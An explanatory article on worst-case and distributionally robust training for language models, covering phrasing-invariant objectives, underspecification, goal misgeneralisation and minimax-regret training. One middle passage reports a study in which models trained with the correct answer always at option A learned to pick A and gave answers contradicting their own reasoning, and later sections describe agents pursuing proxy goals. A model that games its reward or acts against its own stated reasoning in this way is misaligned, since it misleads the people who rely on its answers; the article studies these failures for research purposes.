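# Worst-case training over inputs with the same meaning, compared with training on a fixed input distribution

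## Average-case and worst-case training compared

The usual way to train a machine-learning model is to look for the best average performance over a set of examples. A language model trained this way can answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another that means the same thing. Worst-case training over inputs with the same meaning instead finds the wording of each request that the model handles worst, and improves the model on that wording. The mathematics comes from distributionally robust optimisation, a field that developed in operations research and statistics decades before anyone applied it to language models.

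### From the average to the worst distribution

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the model with the lowest average loss on a training sample. In symbols,

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta, z_i).$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $z_1,\dots,z_n$ are the training examples (each an input with its correct answer), and the loss $\ell(\theta,z_i)$ is larger the worse the model does on $z_i$. Every example has the same weight, $1/n$. If 4 per cent of the sample uses some unusual wording, those examples get only 4 per cent of the weight, so a model can do badly on them while raising the objective only slightly.

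ERM treats the sample as a stand-in for one known distribution of inputs. As Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out, people who make decisions under uncertainty rarely know that distribution precisely, and the decision that looks best can be sensitive to errors in it. Robust optimisation, which Soyster proposed in 1973, drops the probabilities altogether and guards against the single worst value in a set of possible values. That can be far too cautious. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) sits between the two. It keeps probabilities but admits a whole set of candidate distributions, and it chooses the model whose expected loss is lowest under the worst of them:

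$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta,z)\big].$$

The set $\mathcal{Q}$ is the uncertainty set, which Kuhn and many others in operations research call the "ambiguity set". The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}$ is the expected value when examples come from distribution $Q$, and "sup" is the supremum, which can be read here as the maximum. Kuhn and colleagues trace the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. They also connect it with ambiguity aversion, the preference for known odds over unknown ones that many people show in experiments.

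If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the distribution of the training sample, DRO reduces to ERM, so what DRO adds depends on which other distributions are in the set. One common choice is to include every distribution within some distance of the training sample. If that distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, the distributions in the set can reweight the examples in the sample but give no weight to inputs that the sample lacks. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) warn in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that a very broad set of this kind leads to pessimistic models, because training then prepares for distributions that never occur in practice.

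Their own remedy is group DRO. The modeller divides the training data into $m$ groups with distributions $P_1,\dots,P_m$, and the uncertainty set consists of every mixture $q_1P_1+\dots+q_mP_m$, where the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and add up to one. In one of their applications the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They formed six groups, by crossing the three possible answers with the presence or absence of a negation word, since models tend to take "never" or "nobody" as a sign of contradiction. The expected loss of a mixture is the weighted average of the group losses. It is linear in the weights, so its maximum lies at a corner of the set of possible weights, where one group has weight one and the rest have zero. The worst mixture is simply the worst group:

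$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g\in\{1,\dots,m\}}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta,z)\big].$$

The choice of groups determines what worst-case training protects against. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies the same method to training a language model on reasoning problems. It groups prompts by difficulty, and an adversary puts more weight on the groups with the highest mean loss. This may well help on hard problems, but it offers no particular protection against rewording, because the prompts are not grouped by meaning.

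### An uncertainty set made of phrasings

Worst-case training can protect against rewording only if the uncertainty set contains rewordings. A transformation is a rule that turns one input into another, such as a paraphrase or a change of template (the fixed text that surrounds a question). The semantic equivalence class of a task instance is the set of all inputs obtainable from it by transformations that leave the correct answer unchanged. A related, older idea comes from image recognition. *The geometry of invariant learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026) uses the orbit of an input, which is the set of all its transformed versions under a mathematical group such as the rotations of an image. Two rotations combine into another rotation, and every rotation can be undone, but paraphrases generally lack this structure, which is one reason why results from vision do not carry over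 directly. The condition that the correct answer stays unchanged matters for images too, because a handwritten 6 becomes a 9 when rotated far enough. A given rewrite may not keep the task intact, but for now the transformations are assumed to do so.

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, put semantic equivalence classes into a training objective. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method in which a program checks each response and gives a reward if the response passes. Their models take prompts with three parts: an image, a question, and an instruction about the format of the answer. Since reinforcement learning works with rewards, the signs flip, and the learner maximises where ERM and DRO minimise. The average-case version, when training uses several templates, is

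$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim P_{\mathrm{train}}}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\tau(x))}\big[R(y,\tau(x))\big].$$

The innermost part comes first in practice. The policy $\pi_\theta$, which is the model seen as a rule that gives a probability to each response, receives the transformed prompt $\tau(x)$ and produces a response $y$, and the response earns a reward $R$. The formula averages that reward over responses, then over transformations $\tau$ with the probabilities $P_{\mathrm{train}}$ that training happens to use, then over task instances $x$ from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The worst-case objective of Tang and colleagues changes only the middle step:

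$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\rho_x\in\Delta(\mathcal{T})}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\rho_x}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\tau(x))}\big[R(y,\tau(x))\big]\Big].$$

$\mathcal{T}$ is the family of transformations that preserve the task, $\Delta(\mathcal{T})$ is the set of all probability distributions over that family, and "inf" is the infimum, the counterpart of "sup" for minima. For each task separately, an imagined adversary picks the distribution of phrasings $\rho_x$ that gives the model the lowest reward. The learner then maximises the average of these worst-case rewards over tasks. Tang and colleagues present the formula as an ideal, and their training procedure approximates it by other means.

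The adversary may choose any distribution over phrasings, yet never needs more than one phrasing. Fix a task and write $r(\tau)$ for the model's expected reward on it under phrasing $\tau$. Whatever distribution the adversary picks, the result is a weighted average of the values $r(\tau)$, and a weighted average cannot fall below its smallest member. Putting all the weight on the phrasing with the smallest $r(\tau)$ reaches that floor:

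$$\inf_{\rho\in\Delta(\mathcal{T})}\ \sum_{\tau}\rho(\tau)\,r(\tau)\;=\;\min_{\tau}\, r(\tau).$$

This is the same corner argument as in group DRO. If the family is infinite, there may be no single worst phrasing, but the adversary can still get arbitrarily close to the floor with a single phrasing. The argument requires that the adversary can choose any distribution. If the uncertainty set contained only distributions close to the training shares, the worst one would usually spread its weight over several phrasings.

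### A worked example

Suppose people can phrase a task in three ways, which make up 90, 6 and 4 per cent of the training data, and we are choosing between two models. The scores are expected rewards, which one can read as the fraction of correct answers.

| Phrasing | Share of training | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Second | 6% | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Third | 4% | 0.40 | 0.90 |
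| Average, weighted by share | | 0.928 | 0.918 |
| Worst phrasing | | 0.40 | 0.90 |

Model A's average is $0.90\times0.98+0.06\times0.50+0.04\times0.40=0.928$, and model B's, calculated the same way, is 0.918. Average-case training therefore selects A by a margin of 0.01, whereas worst-case training selects B because its worst case is 0.50 better than A's.

Both preferences are reasonable. If the people who use the model phrase things exactly as the training data do, A gives ten more correct answers per thousand requests, and a developer who picks B gives up, in exchange for robustness, six points on the phrasing that nearly everyone uses. But a small change in the shares removes A's advantage. If the first phrasing's share falls from 90 to 88 per cent and the second and third stay in the ratio of six to four, the two averages are equal. With equal shares for all three, A averages 0.63 and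 B 0.91. The worst-case ranking does not depend on the shares, so it is the same under all these mixtures.

Model A might score 0.95 and model B 0.10 on a fourth phrasing that the training data lack, or the reverse. Either way, the averages stay at 0.928 for A and 0.918 for B, and the worst scores stay at 0.40 and 0.90, because neither calculation includes the fourth phrasing. Read literally, the formula of Tang and colleagues does cover it, because $\mathcal{T}$ contains every transformation that preserves the task. If model B scored 0.10 on this phrasing, it would then score below A on the worst case as well as on average. But a training run uses only a finite set of transformations, called the transformation pool. Any guarantee about a phrasing outside the pool needs a further assumption about that phrasing.

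### One phrasing for all inputs, or one for each

With a single task there is only one way to take the worst case. With many tasks there are two, and they can give very different answers. Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, set them side by side. Their own framework has an adversary who commits to one transformation and applies it to every input. The more usual setting in research on adversarial attacks has an adversary who sees each input first and picks a transformation to suit it. With $r(x,\tau)$ for the expected reward on task $x$ under phrasing $\tau$, the two leave the model with

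$$\min_{\tau}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[r(x,\tau)\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\min_{\tau}\, r(x,\tau)\big].$$

The difference is whether the minimum is taken outside or inside the average over tasks. Taking it inside can never give a larger value, because an adversary who chooses separately for each input can make the same choice every time.

Two questions and two templates are enough to pull them apart.

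| | Template 1 | Template 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | right | wrong |
| Question 2 | wrong | right |

Suppose a model answers question 1 correctly only in template 1 and question 2 correctly only in template 2. If an adversary must use the same template for both questions, accuracy is 50 per cent whichever template it picks. This equals the average over all four question-template pairs, so by this measure the model appears completely insensitive to wording. If the adversary can choose a template for each question, it puts question 1 in template 2 and question 2 in template 1, and accuracy falls to 0.

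Published evaluations can mislead in the same way. In *ProSA*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) criticise comparing templates by their average score over a dataset, citing a model whose template averages barely differ while its answers to single questions change from one template to another. They instead compute the difference in correctness between every pair of prompts for each question, then average over the pairs and then over the questions. They generally regard a value below 0.1 as robust. In the two-by-two example the value is 1, the highest possible, although the template averages are equal.

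The example is contrived, but the pattern is common. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) tested four models from two families and found that a single template is rarely the best or the worst across all examples. The interaction between template and example, which is the part of the effect that neither explains alone, accounted for 54 per cent of the variability on individual examples on average, and for more than 70 per cent on some tasks. These figures are shares of variance and do not directly measure the distance between the two worst cases, but they imply that an adversary using one template for every example will miss much of the sensitivity.

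The appropriate adversary depends on who writes the prompt. If a company puts every customer's question into one fixed template, the first adversary, which picks a single wording for all inputs, is the better fit, because a bad template would affect every customer. It also fits a case described by Montasser and colleagues, in which an attacker writes one attack prompt in advance and attaches it to every request. When users write their own prompts, the second adversary, which picks the worst wording for each input, is more realistic. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) observes that real queries often do not separate into a general instruction and a particular input, so there is no shared template to vary. It defines worst prompt performance for each query as the lowest score across paraphrases of equal meaning and fluency, then averages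 over queries.

The objective of Tang and colleagues is of this second kind because it takes the infimum inside the expectation over tasks. They call it "group-DRO-style" and note one practical difference from classical group DRO, which is that the groups come from transformations instead of a ready-made division of the data. The order of the minimum and the average also differs, and this can matter more. Ordinary group DRO with one group per template chooses the worst template for the whole dataset, and would give 50 per cent in the example. Group DRO can reproduce the per-question adversary only if it has a group for every possible assignment of templates to questions. That makes four groups for two questions and two templates, and $k^N$ for $N$ questions and $k$ templates. These groups don't have to be listed, because the minimum can be found separately for each question, using $N\times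 k$ evaluations in total.

### Augmentation remains an average

Many developers already train on several wordings of each prompt, which can look like worst-case training and is something else. Augmentation means adding transformed copies of the training inputs and minimising the average loss over them. Sadrieh describes the common form for language models: single-template fine-tuning renders each training example with one template, and multi-template fine-tuning adds the same example rendered with others. The training set grows, and the procedure is still ERM. Gong, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *MaxUp*, write the two objectives next to each other. For an input $x_i$ with transformed copies $x_{i1},\dots,x_{im}$, whose correct answers are left out of the notation, they are

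$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m \ell(\theta,x_{ij})\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{1\le j\le m}\ \ell(\theta,x_{ij}).$$

Augmentation minimises the average loss over the $m$ copies of each input, while the worst-case objective minimises the maximum, taken separately for each input. A worst-case training step computes the loss on all $m$ copies but updates the model only on the worst one. Gong and colleagues also analysed the case where the copies are the original input plus a little random noise. The average loss over the copies then differs from the original loss only by a term of second order in the size of the noise, because the first-order effects cancel. The maximum keeps a first-order term, which penalises models whose loss changes steeply with the input. The calculation assumes that inputs vary continuously, so it applies to text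 at most by analogy.

In the second formula, Gong and colleagues draw the copies at random, and a maximum over a few random draws is a compromise between the average and the true worst case. If the three phrasings in the worked example are drawn with their training shares as probabilities, one draw per task gives the average score, which is 0.928 for model A and 0.918 for model B. With two draws, keeping the worse, A's expected score falls to 0.881 and B's only to 0.916, so B is now preferred. But even with four draws, the third phrasing turns up only about 15 per cent of the time. The result still depends on the coverage distribution, meaning the probabilities with which training draws transformations from the pool, whereas a maximum over the complete list does not.

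A more deliberate compromise comes from Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Reweighting Augmented Samples by Minimizing the Maximal Expected Loss*. Their adversary may put any weights on the copies of one input but pays a penalty for departing from equal weights, with a constant $\lambda$ that sets the size of the penalty. The best weights for the adversary then have a simple form:

$$w_j=\frac{\exp(\ell_j/\lambda)}{\sum_{k}\exp(\ell_k/\lambda)},$$

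where $\ell_j$ is the loss on copy $j$. Take model A again, and let its loss be one minus its score, which gives 0.02, 0.50 and 0.60. With $\lambda=1$ the weights are 0.23, 0.37 and 0.41, not far from equal. With $\lambda=0.1$ the third phrasing has a weight of 0.73, and with $\lambda=0.01$ it has practically all of it. A large penalty therefore gives augmentation with equal shares, and a vanishing one gives the maximum.

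The distinction between average-case and worst-case training disappears when some available model makes no errors under any transformation in the pool. Minimising the average error then finds a model with no errors on the training data, so its maximum error there is also zero. Montasser and colleagues show that running ERM once on the fully augmented data is enough in that case. When no such model exists, a model can have a low average error but a high maximum error, as model A does.

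The worst-case error can also hide differences between models. Montasser and colleagues give an example with three models and three transformations. The first model has error rates of 1, 1 and 49 per cent, the second 1, 49 and 49 per cent, and the third 49 per cent on all three transformations. Every model has a worst-case error of 49 per cent, so a learner that minimizes only the worst case may return the third. The average errors are 17, 33 and 49 per cent, so minimizing the average selects the first model.

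## What a fixed training distribution leaves undetermined

In the worked example, a fourth phrasing was missing from the training data, so it had no effect on either model's training score. Missing phrasings have no effect on any objective that averages over a fixed distribution of prompts, because the average depends only on how the model responds to prompts that the distribution can produce. Two models can therefore tie for the best possible training score and still behave differently in use. If a phrasing is rare in training instead of absent, the scores are no longer exactly tied, but they can be so close that an imperfect training run might end with either model. Tang and colleagues prove a result about absent phrasings. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove one about rare situations and show what a worst-case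 objective can do about them.

### A template that training never used

Tang and colleagues fix a single task, such as one question about one image, and vary only the instruction. Each instruction specifies an answer format, and the reward program checks both the format and the answer. Suppose every training template requires the final answer in a box, and one unseen template, $\tau_B$, requires it on a last line after the word "Answer". Policy $\pi_1$ always puts the correct answer in a box, while policy $\pi_2$ puts it in whatever format the prompt specifies.

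On the training templates the two policies produce the same responses. Both earn the maximum reward $R_{\max}$ every time, so both are optimal in training. On $\tau_B$, policy $\pi_2$ again earns $R_{\max}$, but $\pi_1$ still produces a box and earns the minimum, $R_{\min}$. The proof assumes that the policies behave identically on every other template, so their expected rewards in use differ only through $\tau_B$. If $m_B$ is the share of prompts in use that have this template, the difference is

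$$\mathcal{R}(\pi_2,P_{\mathrm{test}})-\mathcal{R}(\pi_1,P_{\mathrm{test}})=m_B\,(R_{\max}-R_{\min}).$$

With a share of 0.2 and rewards from 0 to 1, it is 0.2. This is Proposition B.5, which Tang and colleagues call a non-identifiability result because the training objective cannot identify the policy that follows instructions. They add that not every optimal policy has the defect, since $\pi_2$ is also optimal. If there are several unseen formats, their shares add up, so even a long list of them makes little difference if people rarely use them.

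The two policies earn the same reward on every training template, so taking the worst case over those templates does not distinguish them. To distinguish them, the worst case must also include $\tau_B$. The score of $\pi_1$ then drops to $R_{\min}$, however rarely $\tau_B$ appears in use.

### How restrictive the assumptions are

The mildest of the proof's three assumptions is restricted coverage, that training draws its templates from a limited set. Almost every training run satisfies it.

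The argument also assumes that the available policies include both $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. This is a reasonable idealisation for a large neural network. Both policies must be perfect on every training template, and they must agree exactly everywhere except on $\tau_B$. But a real network uses the same parameters for all templates, so it may be unable to change its behaviour on one without affecting the others.

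The most restrictive assumption is that no response can satisfy both the unseen format and a training format. A paraphrase that changes the question but not the format instruction does not meet this condition. Neither does a template that asks for a short explanation followed by a box, because the same response can satisfy a plain request for a box. The proof also assumes a checker that gives the lowest possible reward to a correct answer in the wrong format. A person would probably accept such an answer, though a program that has to extract it might not. Read strictly, the proposition is about following format instructions, and it does not show that a model will misunderstand a reworded question.

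But the tie has little to do with formats. For any unseen paraphrase, we can replace $\pi_1$ with a policy that answers wrongly on that paraphrase and correctly everywhere else. Its training reward is still the maximum, and its shortfall in use is again the paraphrase's share times the reward range. The disjoint formats make the example more plausible, because training on boxes could easily produce the simple habit of always using a box, whereas a policy that fails on exactly one paraphrase looks contrived.

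### Continuous inputs and graded rewards

Tang and colleagues also prove a broader version, Proposition B.6, for inputs that are points in a continuous space. The inputs met in use have a probability density over this space, while the training inputs are finite in number or lie on a lower-dimensional surface, like a sheet of paper in a room. An input met in use therefore has probability zero of being a training input. Changing the correct answer to a wrong one throughout any region outside the training set leaves the training score unchanged, even if that region has positive probability in use. If the region is everything outside the training set, the resulting model is right on its training data and wrong on practically every input it meets in use.

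This assumption fits text badly, because text prompts are discrete and some, such as common short questions, recur word for word. It fits images better. The general observation that agreement on the training set implies nothing about other inputs, without some restriction on the admissible rules, is still useful for text.

The proposition also considers one such restriction, in which training picks the simplest of the policies that tie for the best score. This helps only where the correct rule is simpler than the shortcuts that fit the same data. Always using a box is arguably simpler than reading the instruction.

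A more informative reward might seem to be a way out. Proposition B.7 covers dense rewards, which grade a response on several components instead of passing or failing it. Tang and colleagues split such a reward into a part that depends on the prompt, such as the format check, and a part that does not, such as a score for the content. They start from any policy that is optimal in training, perfect or not, and extend it to $\tau_B$ in two ways, one using a training format and the other the requested format. The two extensions tie in training as before, and their difference in use is

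$$m_B\,(\Delta_{\mathrm{dep}}-\Delta_{\mathrm{inv}}).$$

Here $\Delta_{\mathrm{dep}}$ is the advantage on $\tau_B$ that the prompt-dependent part gives to the policy with the requested format, and $\Delta_{\mathrm{inv}}$ is any advantage that the other part gives to the other policy. If these are 0.6 and 0.1 and the share is 0.2, the difference is 0.1. If a content score rates both responses equally, $\Delta_{\mathrm{inv}}$ is zero and the format gap is not reduced. Grading responses more finely changes the size of the gap, but training still doesn't evaluate any response to $\tau_B$.

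### What training does where the objective is silent

All three propositions describe what the objective permits. Tang and colleagues state that the first is "not a learnability claim about any particular training algorithm", and they say much the same of the second. Real training starts from a particular model and changes it step by step, so it might reach the intended policy every time, even though the objective doesn't require it.

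Experiments show that training on a fixed distribution often does not determine how a model behaves on other inputs, a problem known in supervised learning as underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes the usual procedure, which is to choose a model with low average loss on the training distribution and then confirm the choice on held-out examples from the same distribution. This test cannot distinguish models that differ only on inputs outside that distribution. According to *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022), D'Amour and colleagues found that models trained from different random seeds performed similarly on data from the training distribution, but their performance varied widely on data from other distributions.

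Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model remains capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The model learns a proxy goal that calls for the same behaviour as the intended goal in training, and the difference appears only when the two goals call for different behaviour. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) produced this in language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models by reinforcement learning on 1,266 of them, always with the correct answer as option A, so solving the problem and simply choosing A earned the same reward. Moving the correct answer to another position preserves the task, but this transformation was absent from training. They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the correct option in a random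 position.

Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, got about 67 per cent right after training with shuffled options. After training with the answer always at A, it chose A 99 per cent of the time and got about 26 per cent right, where guessing would give 25 per cent. The larger Qwen2.5 models largely kept their accuracy under the same reward, but size does not explain everything, since Llama 3.1 8B ended up choosing A in 94 per cent of cases. The objective was the same for all these models, so it did not determine which policy they learned.

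The model often chose the wrong option even though it could do the mathematics. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, a second language model acting as judge found that the written reasoning supported the correct answer but the chosen option was wrong in 66 per cent of test cases, compared with 6 per cent after training with shuffled options. A stricter check, which looked for the correct number in the reasoning, gave 19 per cent, which was also much higher than after shuffled training.

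What a model tends to do before training may be part of the explanation. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse an idealised model that is a weighted mixture of fixed behaviours, where reinforcement learning can change only the weights. Behaviours with less than the highest training reward die out. If behaviours $i$ and $j$ tie for the highest reward $r^*$, and $\bar R$ is the current average reward of the mixture, then gradient ascent on the usual softmax weights gives

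$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{w_i}{w_j}=(w_i-w_j)\,(r^*-\bar R).$$

The right-hand side is positive whenever $i$ has more weight than $j$ and some inferior behaviour remains, so an initial lead grows. By this calculation, a model that already solves most problems would tend to keep solving them, and one that favours A early on would come to favour it more. Real networks can also change the behaviours themselves, which the calculation doesn't allow. In a deliberately artificial experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues prepared a small model so that reinforcement learning on questions with one label cut its accuracy on the same questions with another label from 40 per cent to zero. This shows that such failures can occur, but it is little evidence of how often they arise naturally.

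Behaviour that the training objective leaves undetermined can still be predictable. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes, some in one stage and some in two stages with different objects. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, a choice it had never faced in training. A single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would prefer in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs. Shape usually counted for more than colour, and preferences from the first stage often survived the second. So the undetermined behaviour can depend on which features stand out and on what the model learned earlier, neither of which appears in the formula for the average reward.

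### When the revealing cases are rare

Adding some of the missing cases to the training data can fail to fix this if they make up too small a share of it. A model that exactly maximised the average reward would have to handle them, but no training run is exact, and failing on a small enough share of cases can lower the average by less than the training error.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that searches a maze for cheese. In training, the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy is to reach the corner. When the cheese is in the corner, the mouse takes the same route under either goal, so its behavior shows which goal it has learned only when the cheese is somewhere else.

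Each maze is a level, written $\theta$, and $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ there, meaning its total reward with later rewards counting for less. The regret of a policy in a level is how far its expected return falls short of the best achievable there:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

A mouse that sits in the corner while the cheese is elsewhere has high regret. If walls cut off the cheese, every policy has zero return and therefore zero regret.

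The theorem divides levels into two kinds. In a non-revealing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. In a revealing level, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues call "distinguishing", some policy that is optimal for the proxy has an intended return more than $C$ below the best possible. Revealing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training and a larger share $\beta$ of use, and the rest are non-revealing. Returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy counts as a successful outcome of training if its average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average.

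By Theorem 1, if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, some policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best training average but, in use, pursues the proxy goal perfectly and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best intended return. The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere and, in each revealing level, does so in a way that loses more than $C$ of the intended return. This policy loses nothing in non-revealing levels and at most 1 in revealing levels, since returns lie between 0 and 1. Its average loss in training is therefore at most $\alpha$, which is within the tolerance $\varepsilon$. In use, it loses more than $C$ on a share $\beta$ of levels.

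With 1 per cent revealing levels in training and a tolerance of 0.01, the policy with the wrong goal therefore counts as near-optimal. If 90 per cent of levels in use are revealing and $C=0.5$, its shortfall there exceeds $0.9\times0.5=0.45$. The same arithmetic applies to prompts if we treat a level as a prompt and a revealing level as a wording on which some shortcut fails. Like the propositions about absent templates, the theorem shows that a bad policy is possible, but not that training will find it. How much the theorem matters in practice also depends on $\varepsilon$, which is hard to know for a real training run.

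### Minimax expected regret

The objective that Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose in place of the average is minimax expected regret:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\Lambda\in\Delta(\Theta)}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\big[G(\pi;\theta)\big].$$

An adversary chooses the distribution of levels $\Lambda$ on which the policy has the highest expected regret, and the learner chooses the policy for which this maximum is lowest. This game is a form of DRO in which regret is the loss and the uncertainty set contains every distribution over the set of levels $\Theta$. As with phrasings, the adversary needs only the worst level. For a mouse that ignores the cheese, the worst level is a maze with the cheese far from the corner. The adversary can choose that maze every time, even if it makes up one training level in a hundred thousand.

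According to Theorem 2, if a policy's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable, its expected return in deployment is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, whatever the distribution of levels. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero, because a policy that sees which level it is in can act optimally in each, so the policy's worst-case regret is at most $\varepsilon$. Its regret in deployment cannot be higher, because the adversary could have chosen the deployment distribution. This bound does not depend on the training share $\alpha$.

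Conversely, any policy that stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best return under every possible distribution of levels must be within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum, however it was trained. If the adversary is imperfect but always finds a distribution within $\eta$ of the highest regret, the guarantee weakens from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon+\eta$.

The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can reach. Nobody has to know beforehand which levels are revealing or what the proxy is, but training must be able to generate the revealing ones. This is fairly easy in a simulated maze but much harder in language, where training must be able to produce every wording that matters. Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept that their approach needs different assumptions if every level available before deployment is non-revealing.

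The reward must also be correct in the revealing levels. This requirement may be less likely to hold in practice, since designers tend to specify rewards for ordinary cases. An adversary that searches for unusual cases will also find those where the reward is wrong, and training would then push the policy towards the wrong behaviour.

The guarantee also requires that the policy can tell which level it is in. Suppose two levels look identical but reward opposite actions, with a return of 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one. The best a policy can do is choose each action half the time, which leaves a worst-case regret of 0.5. An objective that minimises only worst-case regret then gives no benefit for reducing regret below 0.5 in other levels. If the ambiguous pair never occurs in use and all other levels can be solved, the policy is guaranteed only to come within $\varepsilon+0.5$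 of the best return, which is nearly useless. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove this weaker guarantee, and they suggest refining the objective so that it goes on to reduce regret in the remaining levels.

### Why the lowest reward is a poor target across tasks

Maximising the lowest expected reward over levels, without using regret, can fail. An example has two mazes, one where the mouse can reach the cheese and one where walls block the way. Ignoring the discount for later rewards, the returns are as follows.

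| | Cheese reachable | Cheese cut off | Lowest reward | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy that finds the cheese | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy that ignores the cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both policies have a lowest reward of zero, so maximizing the lowest reward does not favor either one. Regret measures how far each return falls short of the best possible return, so both policies have zero regret in the impossible maze. The general theorem is that a policy can be optimal for worst-case reward even if, in all other levels, it earns only enough to stay above the best return achievable in the hardest ones.

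Abdel Sadek and colleagues saw this happen when they replaced the regret-seeking adversary with one that selected for low returns. In most runs of the cheese-in-the-corner task, about 80 per cent of the levels it kept were unsolvable, compared with about 18 per cent of the ordinary levels it could draw from. The trained policies did badly even in ordinary levels, probably because they hardly ever received a reward to learn from.

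This looks like an objection to the objective of Tang and colleagues, which uses the worst-case reward. It is not one so long as the phrasings really are equivalent. Fix a task, and let $r^*$ be the best achievable reward, the same for every phrasing. The regret under phrasing $\tau$ is $r^*-r(\tau)$, and

$$\max_{\tau}\big[r^*-r(\tau)\big]=r^*-\min_{\tau}r(\tau).$$

For a single task, the phrasing with the highest regret is also the one with the lowest reward, so minimizing worst-case regret is the same as maximizing worst-case reward. The two objectives remain the same after averaging over tasks, because Tang and colleagues' adversary picks the phrasing but not the task. An impossible task adds the same amount to every policy's score, so it does not crowd out the other tasks. The concern about impossible tasks applies more strongly to methods that shift weight to whichever group of problems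 has the highest loss, since some of those problems may be too hard for any available model. It also applies if a supposed rewrite destroys the question, because every policy does badly on the garbled version and the worst-case score for that task no longer distinguishes good policies from bad ones.

### Experiments in grid worlds

Theorem 2 assumes an adversary that finds the highest regret and a learner that responds almost perfectly. To see how far real methods fall short of these assumptions, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three mazes of 13 by 13 squares. The first is the cheese-in-the-corner task. In the second, the cheese usually sits on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys and spends them to open chests. Only chests earn a reward, but training levels usually have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key works well. The levels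 that separate this proxy from the true goal have 10 keys and 3 chests, so collecting every key wastes time.

The researchers varied the share of revealing levels from 0.001 per cent to 10 per cent, with 0 and 100 per cent for comparison, and tested the trained policies on revealing levels. They compared domain randomisation, the average-case method, which trains on levels drawn from the fixed mixture, with two regret-based methods. Prioritised level replay trains on a store of 4,096 levels on which the policy's estimated regret is high. ACCEL does the same but also randomly edits stored levels, for example by moving a wall, and keeps the variants with high regret. In the main experiments, the edits could produce slightly changed copies of a revealing level but could not turn an ordinary level into a revealing one.

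Both methods must estimate regret, and therefore the best achievable return. One estimator used the highest return reached on the level so far in training. The other computed the true maximum with a graph algorithm, which is possible in a small maze but not in most real tasks.

Policies trained with domain randomisation learned the wrong goal in the corner and key worlds unless revealing levels made up at least about 10 per cent of training. In the dish world, about 1 per cent was enough. The policies that learned the wrong goal were still competent, since they did well in ordinary levels and pursued the proxy effectively in revealing ones. In the corner world, every regret-based method generalised correctly with 1 per cent revealing levels, and some did so with fewer. ACCEL with the exact regret calculation performed well in all three worlds at every non-zero share tested, down to one level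 in a hundred thousand.

The thresholds depend on the set-up. The mouse sees the maze as a stack of grids, and in the main dish experiments six grids marked the dish but only one marked the cheese. When a single grid marked the dish, even domain randomisation was fairly robust with a small share of unusual cases. Extra grids made agents trained with domain randomisation much more likely to learn the wrong goal but had little effect on those trained with regret-based methods. This agrees with Brown and Young's finding that prominent features steer what an agent learns. Neither 1 per cent nor 10 per cent is therefore a general rule for how many unusual cases to include.

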